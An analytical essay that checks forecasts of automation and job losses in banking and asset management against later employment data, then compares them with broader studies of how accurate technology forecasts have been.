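Holding part of a portfolio in cash can cancel the saving on fees. If shares and bonds together earn 4 percentage points a year more than cash, a portfolio with 30% in cash earns 1.2 points a year less than one with no cash, and that loss is larger than the human adviser's fee. With 6% in cash the loss is about 0.24 points, roughly what other robo-advisors charge openly. Ally, an online bank, offers a "free" portfolio with 30% in cash and a version with 2% in cash for a fee of 0.30%. On these assumptions, the version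 with the fee costs about 0.38 points a year in total, compared with 1.2 for the "free" one.

Few human advisers want a client with $5,000, so many young customers were choosing between a robo-advisor, picking funds themselves and leaving the money in the bank. Morningstar describes robo-advisors as a good starting place for people with simple finances. Most providers now try to move customers to a premium version with human advice once they have saved enough.

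By the end of 2024 the market closely resembled what Binder had described. Vanguard was the only firm to earn Morningstar's top rating, and its hybrid service offers a financial planner for 0.30% to customers with at least $50,000. Schwab, Fidelity, Betterment and Wealthfront came next. Betterment offers human planners for 0.65% to customers with at least $100,000. Wealthfront still offers only software, for 0.25%.

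## Did bank and asset-management jobs disappear on schedule?

Citigroup's analysts thought robo-advice would make human advisers more productive, but their *Digital Disruption* (Ghose, Tian and colleagues, 2016) forecast that American and European banks would cut about 30% of their staff by 2025, mostly by automating retail banking.

| Bank staff | Peak before cuts | 2015 | Forecast for 2025 | Fall, 2015–2025 |
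|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.93 million | 2.57 million | 1.80 million | 30% |
| Europe | 3.26 million | 2.89 million | 1.82 million | 37% |

The text gives 30% for both regions, but the European figures work out to 37%, and Citi doesn't explain the difference. Citi's argument started from branches, which together with their staff made up about 65% of a large bank's retail costs. In a bank with many branches, about 65% of staff did processing work that software could eventually do. Citi thought staff numbers had been falling by about 2% a year and would now fall by 3%.

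The 2% was an average, and most of the American decline came early. By the official count, American staff fell 12% between 2006 and 2009, during the housing crash and the financial crisis, and then only 1% over the next six years. Citi noted that American numbers had been fairly stable since 2009. To reach 1.80 million, they would have had to fall 3.5% a year instead of 0.2%.

### The American count

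Citi's US figure is for credit intermediation, a BLS category that covers banks, credit unions, and lenders that take no deposits, such as mortgage companies. The category had 2,564,000 jobs in December 2025, according to BLS's *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*. Citi had expected it to lose 770,000 jobs, but it lost about 6,000.

Two other counts also rose slightly between 2015 and 2025. Annual averages that include the self-employed went from 2,594,100 (BLS, *Employment for Finance and Insurance*) to 2,606,400 (a later BLS release). The number of staff at banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) went from 2,033,727 at the end of 2015 to 2,047,142 at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC's *Balance Sheet*.

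BLS's *All Employees, Depository Credit Intermediation* gives 1,780,900 jobs for November 2025, very close to Citi's forecast of 1.80 million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The BLS series leaves out lenders that take no deposits, which Citi included in its starting figure of 2.57 million.

### Europe without Britain

For Europe, Citi used the European Central Bank's count of 2.89 million bank employees in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Citi labels the figure 2015, but it is for the end of 2014, and it includes 402,561 people in the United Kingdom, which has since left. The remaining 27 countries had 2,130,467 bank employees in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banking sector*, which reports an analysis by the Italian bank union Fabi.

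| Comparison | Start | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi's forecast | 2.89 million | 1.82 million | 37% |
| Outcome, with Britain in the first figure only | 2.89 million | 2.13 million | 26% |
| Outcome, with Britain in neither | 2.49 million | 2.13 million | 14% |

The careless comparison makes the forecast look about 70% right. The fair one shows that jobs fell by 14%, or about 12% after allowing for a change in the German data, since Fabi's German figure for 2010 is 52,000 lower than the one Citi published. European banks therefore made between a third and two-fifths of the cuts Citi expected.

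Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Europe has lost 921,903 bank jobs since 2010, about 30%, "amidst" mergers, new technology and AI. It appears to count British jobs in the starting figure but not in the later one. Citi's table shows 455,594 British jobs at the start, and without them the fall is 18%. Figures for other countries support this reading, since staff in Germany, France, Italy and Spain together fell by 18%, and the rest of the union would have had to lose 44% to produce the newspaper's total.

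### Branches, mergers and software

Citi's forecast for branches was more accurate. It thought banks in rich countries could close another 30 to 50% of their branches from the 2013 level. Between 2010 and 2025 the EU lost more than 106,000 branches, or 46%, by Fabi's count, though the 2010 figure may again include British branches. Italy, whose figures don't have that problem, lost 43%.

Closing a branch does not remove as many jobs as Citi assumed. Italian banks cut 43% of their branches and 20% of their staff. American banks had almost as many staff at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2009, according to the FDIC, although branches per capita had fallen by nearly 30%.

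The effect of mergers on jobs is harder to separate from that of software, because merging banks close overlapping branches and move their customers onto one computer system. The number of Italian banks in the national banking association fell from 760 in 2010 to 420 in 2025. Across the EU, the number of credit institutions fell 1.9% in 2024, to 4,834, according to the European Banking Federation's *Facts & Figures 2025*. The United States lost 43 banks in the last quarter of 2025, 36 of them through mergers, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. American staff numbers hardly changed over the decade, so neither mergers nor software can affect jobs automatically.

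Comparing countries gives a rough idea of what else was going on.

| Country | Bank staff, 2014 | Bank staff, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 411,012 | 378,127 | −8% |
| Italy | 299,684 | 257,966 | −14% |
| Spain | 201,643 | 166,231 | −18% |
| Cyprus | 10,956 | 6,349 | −42% |

All four countries could buy the same software. France had neither a banking collapse nor a wave of forced mergers, so its 8% cut is the best guide to what ordinary automation and branch closures did. Spain was still reorganizing its savings banks after a property crash. Cyprus, the only one of the four to cut as much as Citi predicted, lost its second-largest bank and its cooperative lenders. SigmaLive's *Cyprus banks cut 4,634 jobs and close 370 branches in ten years* dates the biggest cuts to the years after the 2012–13 crisis. In Germany, the decline began before smartphones. Its banks employed 255,351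 fewer people in 2025 than in 2000, and more than 60% of the fall came before 2010.

Cuts at EU banks are now small. Staff numbers fell 0.80% in 2025 and branch numbers fell 2.62%, according to the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026).

### Two former chief executives

Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays, said in a speech that the number of branches and people in financial services might fall by as much as 50% over ten years, and by at least 20% "even in a less harsh scenario". Mount (2016), in *Your Neighborhood Bank Is About to Have Its 'Uber Moment'*, reported this prediction alongside Citi's forecast, but mistakenly described Citi's figure for all European bank staff as branch employment. The ten years have now passed. The number of branches has fallen by close to 50% in some countries, but bank employment has not fallen by even 20% in the EU as a whole or in the United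 States.

Citi cited Jenkins in support, writing that its own forecast of a 40 to 45% decline was not far from his. But Citi measured from the pre-crisis peak, so its figure included cuts that banks had already made, while Jenkins measured from the time he spoke.

In September 2017 Vikram Pandit, who ran Citigroup from 2007 to 2012, told Bloomberg that AI and robotics could cut jobs by 30% in five years. The headline of Bach (2017), *The Former Head of Citigroup Says 30% of Bank Jobs Will Be Gone*, changed "could" to "will". The article says Pandit meant certain roles and quotes him on the back office, which processes trades and payments. It then converts the 30% into 770,000 American jobs, a Citi figure that covers all bank staff.

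American banks employed 2,084,080 people in the third quarter of 2017 and 2,115,041 in the third quarter of 2022, a rise of 1.5%. If Pandit meant all bank staff, he was wrong about the direction. If he meant back offices, the official totals don't show whether he was right, because a bank could cut its back-office staff by 30% and hire as many programmers and compliance staff as it had cut.

Treating the Citi, Jenkins and Pandit forecasts as independent in 2017 would have led to overconfidence. Citi's forecast drew on Jenkins's, and Pandit's gave the same percentage as Citi's in half the time.

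### Opimas and the 230,000

In *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets: The Next Operational Revolution* (2017), the consultancy Opimas forecast that AI would remove 230,000 capital-markets jobs worldwide by 2025, including about 90,000 in asset management. It also expected financial firms to improve their cost-to-income ratio by 28%, notably by employing fewer people.

Opimas was inconsistent about how many jobs AI would create. It expected technology and data suppliers to replace a third of the lost jobs, or about 77,000, but elsewhere it put the new jobs at close to 30,000, which is a third of the losses it expected in asset management alone. Its forecasts therefore imply a net loss of between 153,000 and 200,000 jobs.

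The cost forecast also doesn't follow from the job forecast. The cost-to-income ratio is costs divided by income, so a 28% improvement would take a firm from 70% to about 50%. Opimas later treated 400,000 jobs as about a fifth of capital markets employment, which implies a total of around two million. On that base, 230,000 jobs are 11.5% of the staff. If pay were the firms' only cost, their costs would fall 11.5%, and to bring the ratio down by 28% their income would also have to grow by

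0.885 / 0.72 − 1 = 23%

without any other increase in costs. If pay were half of all costs, income would have to grow 31%. So most of the improvement would have had to come from higher income or other savings, and a rise in income can have nothing to do with AI. Banks earn more on loans when interest rates go up, for example, as they did after 2021.

No official body counts capital-markets staff worldwide, so Opimas's forecast of 230,000 job cuts can't be checked directly. The closest measure is Coalition Greenwich's count of front-office staff at the largest investment banks, which fell only 2% between 2018 and mid-2025. Opimas may have expected more of the cuts in back offices and at fund managers, which that count leaves out. Even a reliable count would not show whether the forecast was right, because Opimas predicted job losses from AI rather than total headcount.

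| Forecast | Claim | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi, United States | 770,000 fewer staff by 2025 | Between 6,000 fewer and 12,000 more | About zero times the forecast change |
| Citi, Europe | 37% fewer staff by 2025 | 12 to 14% fewer, without Britain | 0.34 to 0.39 times the forecast change |
| Jenkins | 20 to 50% fewer people in ten years | No change in US banks, 12 to 14% fewer in EU banks | Not reached |
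| Pandit | 30% fewer in five years | 1.5% more in US banks | Wrong direction for all staff, unknown for back offices |
| Opimas | 230,000 fewer jobs by 2025 because of AI | 2% fewer front-office staff since 2018 | Can't be scored, looks too high |

### Tellers and cash machines

People who doubt forecasts like these often point to bank tellers. The usual story is that everyone expected ATMs to put tellers out of work, but their numbers rose instead. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times that this was a case of "very stark predictions" that failed, but he didn't name anyone who had made one, and people who repeat the story rarely do. The forecast can't be scored without a date or a figure. The employment record can be checked, and the usual story leaves out the second half of it.

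*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes how ATMs spread. Citibank made the first large push in 1977, spending $50 million on machines for its branches. At first, most customers at one branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. But a transaction cost 27 cents by machine, against $1.07 with a teller, and the machines worked at night. The United States had 31 ATMs per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000. Over the same decades, the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13.

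The number of bank tellers still grew, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School of public policy at the University of Michigan. The economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, gives two reasons. Banks opened more branches because each one was cheaper and laws had loosened the limits on branching. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

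Autor's figures explain less than people usually assume. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. The number of tellers is the number of branches times the tellers in each, so at the figures quoted it would change by a factor of

1.40 × 0.67 = 0.94

which is a small fall. Branches would have had to grow by 50% just to keep the number level. Extra branches therefore explain why the machines did so little harm to tellers in those years, but not why there were so many more tellers in 2010 than in 1970. Some of the growth came outside Autor's period. The number of full-time tellers was flat from 2000 to 2003 and then rose from 275,000 to 342,000 by 2007, according to BLS's *Employed full time*. Cash machines were already everywhere by then, so something else, such as the banks' rush to open branches during the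 housing boom, was probably responsible.

Teller numbers fell steeply after 2010. Oks gives 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, and attributes the decline to mobile banking. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more of them, but banking apps let customers pay bills and deposit cheques without visiting a branch. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. The timing fits the mobile banking explanation, and the financial crisis is a poor explanation because teller numbers were about the same in 2010 as in 2007. Low interest rates may also have contributed, because they make branch deposits less valuable to banks, and Citi listed them in 2016 as a reason for faster staff cuts.

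According to BLS's *Tellers*, there were 339,200 tellers in 2025, including part-timers. That is about 43% fewer than the 600,000 in 2010. (The figure of 332,000 for 2010 covers only full-time tellers, so it isn't comparable.) The 2025 total is still slightly higher than the 1970 one, so Vance's claim that America has more tellers now than when the ATM was invented may be literally true, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Oks calls the claim wrong.

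Total employment at lending firms stayed flat while teller numbers fell. About 96% of tellers work in credit intermediation, the category Citi used. If the same was true in 2010, the category has since lost about 250,000 tellers and gained about 275,000 other staff, an increase of around 14% in non-teller jobs. Citi had predicted a shift from people who process transactions to people who advise customers. The fall in teller numbers fits that prediction, but the totals don't show how many of the other staff give advice.

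BLS expects another 44,700 teller jobs, or 13%, to disappear by 2035 as branches close and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations. That is a decline of 1.4% a year, compared with nearly 4% a year since 2010. Banks will still need to fill about 26,800 teller jobs a year, all to replace people who leave.

### The probabilities of 2013

The best-known estimates of which jobs computers could take come from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. They worked in three steps:

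1. They and other researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not.
2. They described every occupation by nine scores, for things like persuasion, originality and finger dexterity.
3. A statistical model learned which scores went with which label, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

About 47% of American jobs were in occupations that scored high. These are the scores for some jobs in finance:

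| Occupation | Probability | Labelled by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 0.98 | No |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | Yes, as automatable |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | No |
| Financial analysts | 0.23 | No |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | 0.016 | No |

Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that could be automated, though newspapers often treated it as a forecast of job losses. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and a job can be automatable for years before anyone automates it. They wrote that the jobs at risk could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", which puts the deadline somewhere between 2023 and 2033.

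Tellers fit the prediction best so far. They scored 0.98, and more than two-fifths of teller jobs have disappeared since 2010. But the model estimated the chance that a machine could do the whole job, and instead customers stopped needing much of it.

Loan officers got the same score, but it is less informative because the researchers had already labelled them automatable before running the model. There is no sign that their jobs collapsed as tellers' did. Most loan officers work at lending firms, where employment excluding tellers grew by about 14%, though growth in other jobs could hide a moderate fall in loan officers. Analysts, who got a low score, numbered 329,500 in 2018, and BLS expected 6% more by 2028, according to Financial Advisor.

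The score of 0.016 for securities sales agents is the strangest, because that occupation includes traders. Frey and Osborne's model gave chief executives about the same score, and it did so seven years after IBM reported that firms planned to cut traders by 90%. Neither forecast matched what happened on trading floors well, but BLS still expects the broad occupation to grow, so the model looks closer for the occupation as a whole.

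The American Action Forum, a think tank, found that the model often disagreed with the hand labels it had learned from. For example, it gave 0.94 to waiters, whom the researchers had labeled not automatable, and 0.41 to judges' law clerks, whom they had labeled automatable. Some of the labels, rather than the model, may have been wrong, but the disagreements are still a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.58 and 0.23.

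### More financial advisers

The model rated personal financial advisers more likely than not to be automatable, but their number has grown. BLS's household survey counted 221,000 full-time employed advisers in 2000, and the latest figures show 444,000 in 2025. Robo-advisors appeared halfway through that period and attracted several hundred billion dollars.

The other official count, which BLS uses for its projections, is lower but also rose, from 271,700 advisers in 2018 to 299,400 in 2025. In 2019 BLS had projected 290,800 by 2028. The count was already above that in 2025, having grown by 27,700 in seven years when BLS had expected 19,100 in ten. BLS assumes in its projections that technology will change jobs at the usual pace, and even so it underestimated the growth in adviser jobs.

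The household survey count rose 11% in 2025, after falling from 432,000 in 2022 to 400,000 in 2024, while the other count fell between editions. The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs, so it may include insurance and fund sellers who call themselves advisers. Its count also fluctuates from year to year. A single year's change in either count is weak evidence about AI.

### Forecasts still open

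A few years after its first forecast, Opimas made a bigger one. It expected 400,000 capital-markets jobs, up to a fifth of the total, to disappear over the following decade, and asset managers to lose about a third of their staff, according to Finextra's *Up to a fifth of capital markets jobs at risk from automation*. The forecast cited job advertisements from 2019, so its deadline falls around 2030. Finextra noted that headcount had risen sharply in the decade before because of spending on risk management and new rules.

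| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Opimas | 400,000 fewer capital-markets jobs | About 2030 |
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs automatable | Up to about 2033 |
| McKinsey | The US will be short of 100,000 financial advisers | 2034 |
| BLS | 13% fewer tellers | 2035 |
| BLS | 1% more financial advisers | 2035 |

If the losses Opimas expected had come evenly, well over half of the 400,000 jobs would be gone by now. Investment banks' front offices have not had job losses on anything like that scale. Opimas could still be right if AI speeds up the cuts before 2030, or if the cuts are happening at fund managers and in back offices.

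By contrast, the consultancy McKinsey forecasts a shortage of 100,000 advisers by 2034 if their productivity doesn't change, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports. The forecast measures a gap between supply and demand, so it is a poor guide to how many people will have jobs. It also depends heavily on the productivity assumption. If there are about 300,000 advisers in 2034 and clients want the work of 400,000, each adviser has to serve a third more clients to close the gap. That requires productivity growth of 3.2% a year over nine years, which is high for a service business but a modest gain to expect from software that can take notes, prepare meetings and draft financial plans.

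BLS projects almost no growth in the number of advisers and says AI tools "may moderate demand". McKinsey and BLS could both turn out right, since there can be a shortage of advisers even if their number stays flat.

### Cuts in 2026, and what firms blame

American finance has been losing jobs slowly in 2026. Credit intermediation fell from 2,564,000 jobs in December 2025 to 2,537,600 in April, a rate of about 3% a year, which is the rate Citi had expected for the whole decade. It then levelled off, with 2,536,100 jobs in April and 2,535,700 in August before seasonal adjustment. Commercial banks lost 8,900 jobs (0.7%) between April and August, according to BLS's *All Employees, Commercial Banking*. Finance and insurance as a whole lost about 31,000 jobs (0.5%) between June and October, although employment rose slightly from September to October, according to BLS's *All Employees, Finance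 and Insurance*.

These falls are too small to attribute to AI with any confidence. Credit intermediation lost 2.4% of its jobs in 2023 and another 2.4% in 2024, when few banks had AI systems doing much work on their own. The more likely cause in those years was the end of a mortgage lending boom, brought on by higher interest rates.

A firm that says it is cutting jobs because of AI is claiming that the jobs will go, that AI will do the work, and that it would otherwise have kept the workers. Outsiders can usually check only the first claim, and only later. Managers have an incentive to cite AI because investors tend to prefer that explanation to falling revenue or a merger that went badly.

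Announced job cuts add up to a much larger number than the change in bank employment. The Financial Times counted almost 100,000 job cuts announced by big American and European banks in 2015, about a tenth of their staff, a figure Citi cited in its forecast. The following year, employment at American banks rose by about 19,000. Some of the cuts were in Europe, and some took years. Others came from selling businesses whose staff kept their jobs under new owners. Banks also hire while they cut.

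Analysts outside the firms can get the cause wrong too. Il Sole 24 Ore reported 921,903 European job losses alongside mergers, digital technology and AI, but nearly half of that total came from dropping Britain from the count.

Attributions can also miss real automation, because banks often shrink without laying anyone off. Italian banks and unions have an informal understanding that banks hire one person for every two who leave, and a bank-financed fund lets older staff retire early. Italy lost about 63,000 bank jobs between 2010 and 2025, some of them this way. In Cyprus 6,504 people left through voluntary redundancy or retirement, and in March 2026 Eurobank opened another voluntary scheme there for about 300. If a bank doesn't replace a retiring clerk because software now does the work, a tally of layoffs blamed on AI won't include the lost job.

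## Are the errors systematic, and what explains them?

Forecasts of job losses in finance have been far too high when measured against staff totals, which capture losses that layoff announcements miss. Forecasts of how much trading or money would move to machines have come close about half the time.

The table lists the forecasts that come closest to being scorable. "Survey" means the forecaster asked people what they planned or expected, and "trend" means the forecaster extended past growth. "Judgement" covers the rest, including forecasts from research firms whose methods are unclear. A ratio below 1 means that less happened than the forecaster predicted.

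| Forecaster | Kind | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1971 | Capability | Judgement | Computers could run the stock market, no date | Cincinnati, 1980 | Came true, no deadline |
| McKeown, 2007 | Capability | Judgement | A program that answers open questions, perhaps within a few years | ChatGPT, 2022 | About ten years late |
| IDC, about 1999 | Adoption | Judgement | 30% of investors trading online by 2002 | About 14% | 0.47 |
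| Jupiter, about 1999 | Adoption | Judgement | 20.3 million online trading households by 2003 | 8 to 20 million | 0.4–1.0 |
| TowerGroup, before 2002 | Adoption | Judgement | 75% of currency trading electronic by 2002 | 32% among large customers | 0.43 |
| Celent, 2000 | Adoption | Judgement | 50% of currency trading online by 2004 | 43% of customer trading | 0.86 |
| Lee, 2000 | Adoption | Judgement | 25% of bond trading online by 2003 | About 25% | 1.0 |
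| Bond Market Association, 2001 | Adoption | Survey | Over 30% of bond trading electronic by 2004 | 29–35% | About 1 |
| Celent, 2002 | Adoption | Judgement | 60% of bond trading electronic by 2007 | 57% in early 2008 | 0.95 |
| Greenwich, 2003 | Adoption | Survey | 40% of large customers' currency trading online in 2003 | 43% | 1.08 |
| Aite, 2007 | Adoption | Judgement | Programs drive half of US share trades by 2010 | At least 60% in 2009 | At least 1.2 |
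| SEC and Boston Consulting Group (as credited), 2011 | Adoption | Judgement | High-frequency trading over 70% of US share trading by 2015 | About 50% | 0.7 |
| A.T. Kearney, 2015 | Adoption | Survey | $2.2 trillion with US robo-advisors by 2020 | $634–754 billion in 2024 | 0.29–0.34, four years after the deadline |
| Cerulli, 2015 | Adoption | Judgement | $489 billion with US robo-advisors by 2020 | $360–670 billion | 0.7–1.4 |
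| BI Intelligence, about 2015 | Adoption | Judgement | $8 trillion with robo-advisors worldwide by 2020 | $800–950 billion in 2024 | 0.10–0.12, four years after the deadline |
| MyPrivateBanking, 2016 | Adoption | Judgement | $3.7 trillion with hybrid services by 2020 | $800–950 billion in 2024 | 0.22–0.26, four years after the deadline |
| Moody's, 2017 | Adoption | Trend | US index funds overtake active funds in 2021–2024 | December 2023 | Within its range |
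| IBM, 2006 | Displacement | Survey | 90% fewer traders by 2015 | 12–32% fewer staff by desk, 2011–2016 | 0.13–0.36 |
| Jenkins, about 2015 | Displacement | Judgement | At least 20% fewer bank staff in ten years | No fall in the US, 12–14% in the EU | 0–0.7 |
| Citi, 2016 | Displacement | Trend | 770,000 fewer US bank staff by 2025 | 6,000 fewer to 12,000 more | About 0 |
| Citi, 2016 | Displacement | Trend | 37% fewer European bank staff by 2025 | 12–14% fewer | 0.34–0.39 |
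| Pandit, 2017 | Displacement | Judgement | 30% fewer bank jobs by 2022 | 1.5% more | Wrong direction |
| BLS, 2019 | Displacement | Trend | 19,100 more US financial advisers by 2028 | 27,700 more by 2025 | 1.45 so far |

Seven of the 15 adoption forecasts came close, seven were too high, and Aite's was too low. All five forecasts of job losses were too high. If errors were equally likely in both directions, all five would be too high by chance one time in 32. But Citi made two of the five and cited Jenkins, and Pandit repeated Citi's 30% figure. If those four count as one forecast and IBM's as another, both would be too high by chance one time in four.

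The forecasting method is a poor guide to which predictions were right. Moody's extended a trend and got the date right, while Citi took an average fall of 2% a year, raised it to 3%, and was wrong by almost the whole American figure. Surveys did well when they asked people about something they already did, as when Greenwich asked large companies how they traded currencies and the Bond Market Association asked professionals about their own market. They did worse when IBM asked executives about staffing nine years ahead and A.T. Kearney asked consumers about a product that four in five had never heard of.

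Commercial interest doesn't separate the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones well either. Celent and Cerulli sold research, as did Jupiter and BI Intelligence, but the two pairs' forecasts differed greatly in accuracy. IBM had the plainest interest, since it sold equipment meant to replace traders. Moody's and BLS sold no such product, and neither was too bold. Commercial interest probably has more effect on which forecasts get repeated. A.T. Kearney's $2.2 trillion was the most quoted robo-advisor forecast of 2015, and Cerulli published a better one five months later.

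The sample is small and selected, with only 23 forecasts from 21 forecasters. Several of the outcomes are estimates, and changing one adoption forecast from a miss to a hit would raise the hit rate by seven percentage points.

### How technology forecasts do in general

Larger studies help show whether finance is unusual. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts and tested nine attributes. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons doing better. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A follow-up for the US Defense Department also found that method and horizon mattered more than most other attributes, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective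 Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the most useful comparison for finance because it includes economic forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could determine the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, about 35% succeeded.

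| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. All but one of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and one NASA document supplied 19 of the 38 successes for quantitative trends. Without that document, the success rate for quantitative trends is 37%, about the same as for models.

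Mullins found no effect of forecast horizon on accuracy. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time. The scoring rule explains at least part of this, because the window in which a forecast counts as correct widens with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a thirty-year one. So the result doesn't show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

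About six or seven of the 20 finance forecasts in the table whose deadlines have passed would meet the same rule, or roughly a third, so finance looks typical. Its horizons were mostly shorter, which should have helped, but the rule also allows less error on shorter forecasts, under a year for a three-year one.

Success rates also varied by subject. In Mullins's sample, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 18% of economic ones. More than half of the economic forecasts used scenarios, one of the weaker methods, so subject may not fully explain the gap. Still, the pattern was the same in finance, where forecasters were better at predicting what machines would take over than what would happen to jobs.

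Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, checked 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. Fewer than half came true, but about 80% of those on computers and communication did, the highest rate of any field. Albright credits steady trends in falling cost and rising capability that were already visible in 1967. Forecasts of what technology will be able to do in finance rest on those same trends, but nobody has found a comparable trend for how fast customers change their habits.

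### Futurists, and how to grade them

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. The writers were famous for their stories, so choosing them should not favour people who happened to guess well. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts every ambiguous case as a miss, which is stricter than Karnofsky's own scoring.

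| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concludes that futurists such as Asimov do about as well as you'd expect from a thoughtful person making a reasonable attempt. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964, for example, that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. But most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were difficult, technical and dated, and seven of those were ambiguous or near misses.

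The programmer Luu, writing the same year, reached a much harsher verdict. Luu graded the predictions of people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, taking each prediction as written. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%, although he claims 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

Luu also objected to Karnofsky's scoring. Arb had marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which can't be false. Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine, partly because of a volunteer exercise that scored 105 predictions for 2019. Luu pointed out that only three of them had an average rating that rounded to "true". Adding up every rater's votes had produced a misleading figure of 12%.

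Some grades changed after readers objected. Arb marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that one continental "brain" would control all aircraft. After a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, the data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous. Another reader doubted that the sample was neutral, because writers whose futures had aged badly were less likely to become classics. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to grade predictions from one of Asimov's articles. Ten of them matched entries in Arb's list, and seven of those got the same score.

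A futurist's hit rate depends heavily on who grades it, and hit rates of 7% and 47% don't measure the same thing. Short horizons don't guarantee a high score. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that forecasts the next 12 months and later grades itself, had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025.

Luu's explanation of the errors is more helpful than the percentages. The weak forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, despite also expecting mobile phones to spread. The better forecasters knew their subjects in depth. In finance, lack of knowledge is at most a partial explanation. Melamed understood the trading pits as well as anyone in 1977 and thought them irreplaceable, and IBM's survey also went to insiders,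 402 business leaders in the industry.

### Too much soon, too little later?

Mullins found that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, and Fye et al. found the same for their sample. These findings don't fit a popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate what technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If that were a general law, events forecast for the distant future should tend to happen earlier than predicted.

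Those results make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because the error in a date can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Forecasts that never come true are therefore left out, no matter how bold they were. Including them would shift the balance towards overestimation, at long horizons as well as short ones.

The S-curves described earlier show when the saying should hold. Suppose a new service has 1% of its market and a forecaster expects it to gain three percentage points a year, reaching 16% after five years and 31% after ten. If the ceiling is 80%, the actual shares are 10.7% and 52.2%, so the forecast is too high at five years and too low at ten. If the ceiling is 20%, the actual shares are 7.8% and 17.7%, so the forecast is too high both times. The saying holds for technologies that end up nearly everywhere, which are the ones people remember.

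Index funds fit the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In the mid-1990s, a 30% share of the industry's assets seemed a daring idea, but index funds passed half in 2023. The Chicago trading pits also fit, since sceptics were right for two decades and then badly wrong. Forecasts of bank jobs don't fit, because they were too high after ten years as well as after five. Robo-advisors don't fit so far, but the saying doesn't specify when the short run ends, so its defenders can always answer that the long run hasn't arrived, and no record can refute it completely.

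### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including newer computing and energy ones, and estimated an average delay of 41 years.

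Newer technologies spread faster. In the 2008 version of their study, Comin and Hobijn found that technologies reached countries an average of 47 years after they were invented, and that those invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years sooner, according to Foresight Institute's *More on the "is technological change accelerating front, from Ars Technica*. That trend has to flatten, because otherwise the lag would reach zero for technologies invented 109 years after the average one in the sample. The same report gives a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average lag is almost useless for predicting when any particular technology will be adopted.

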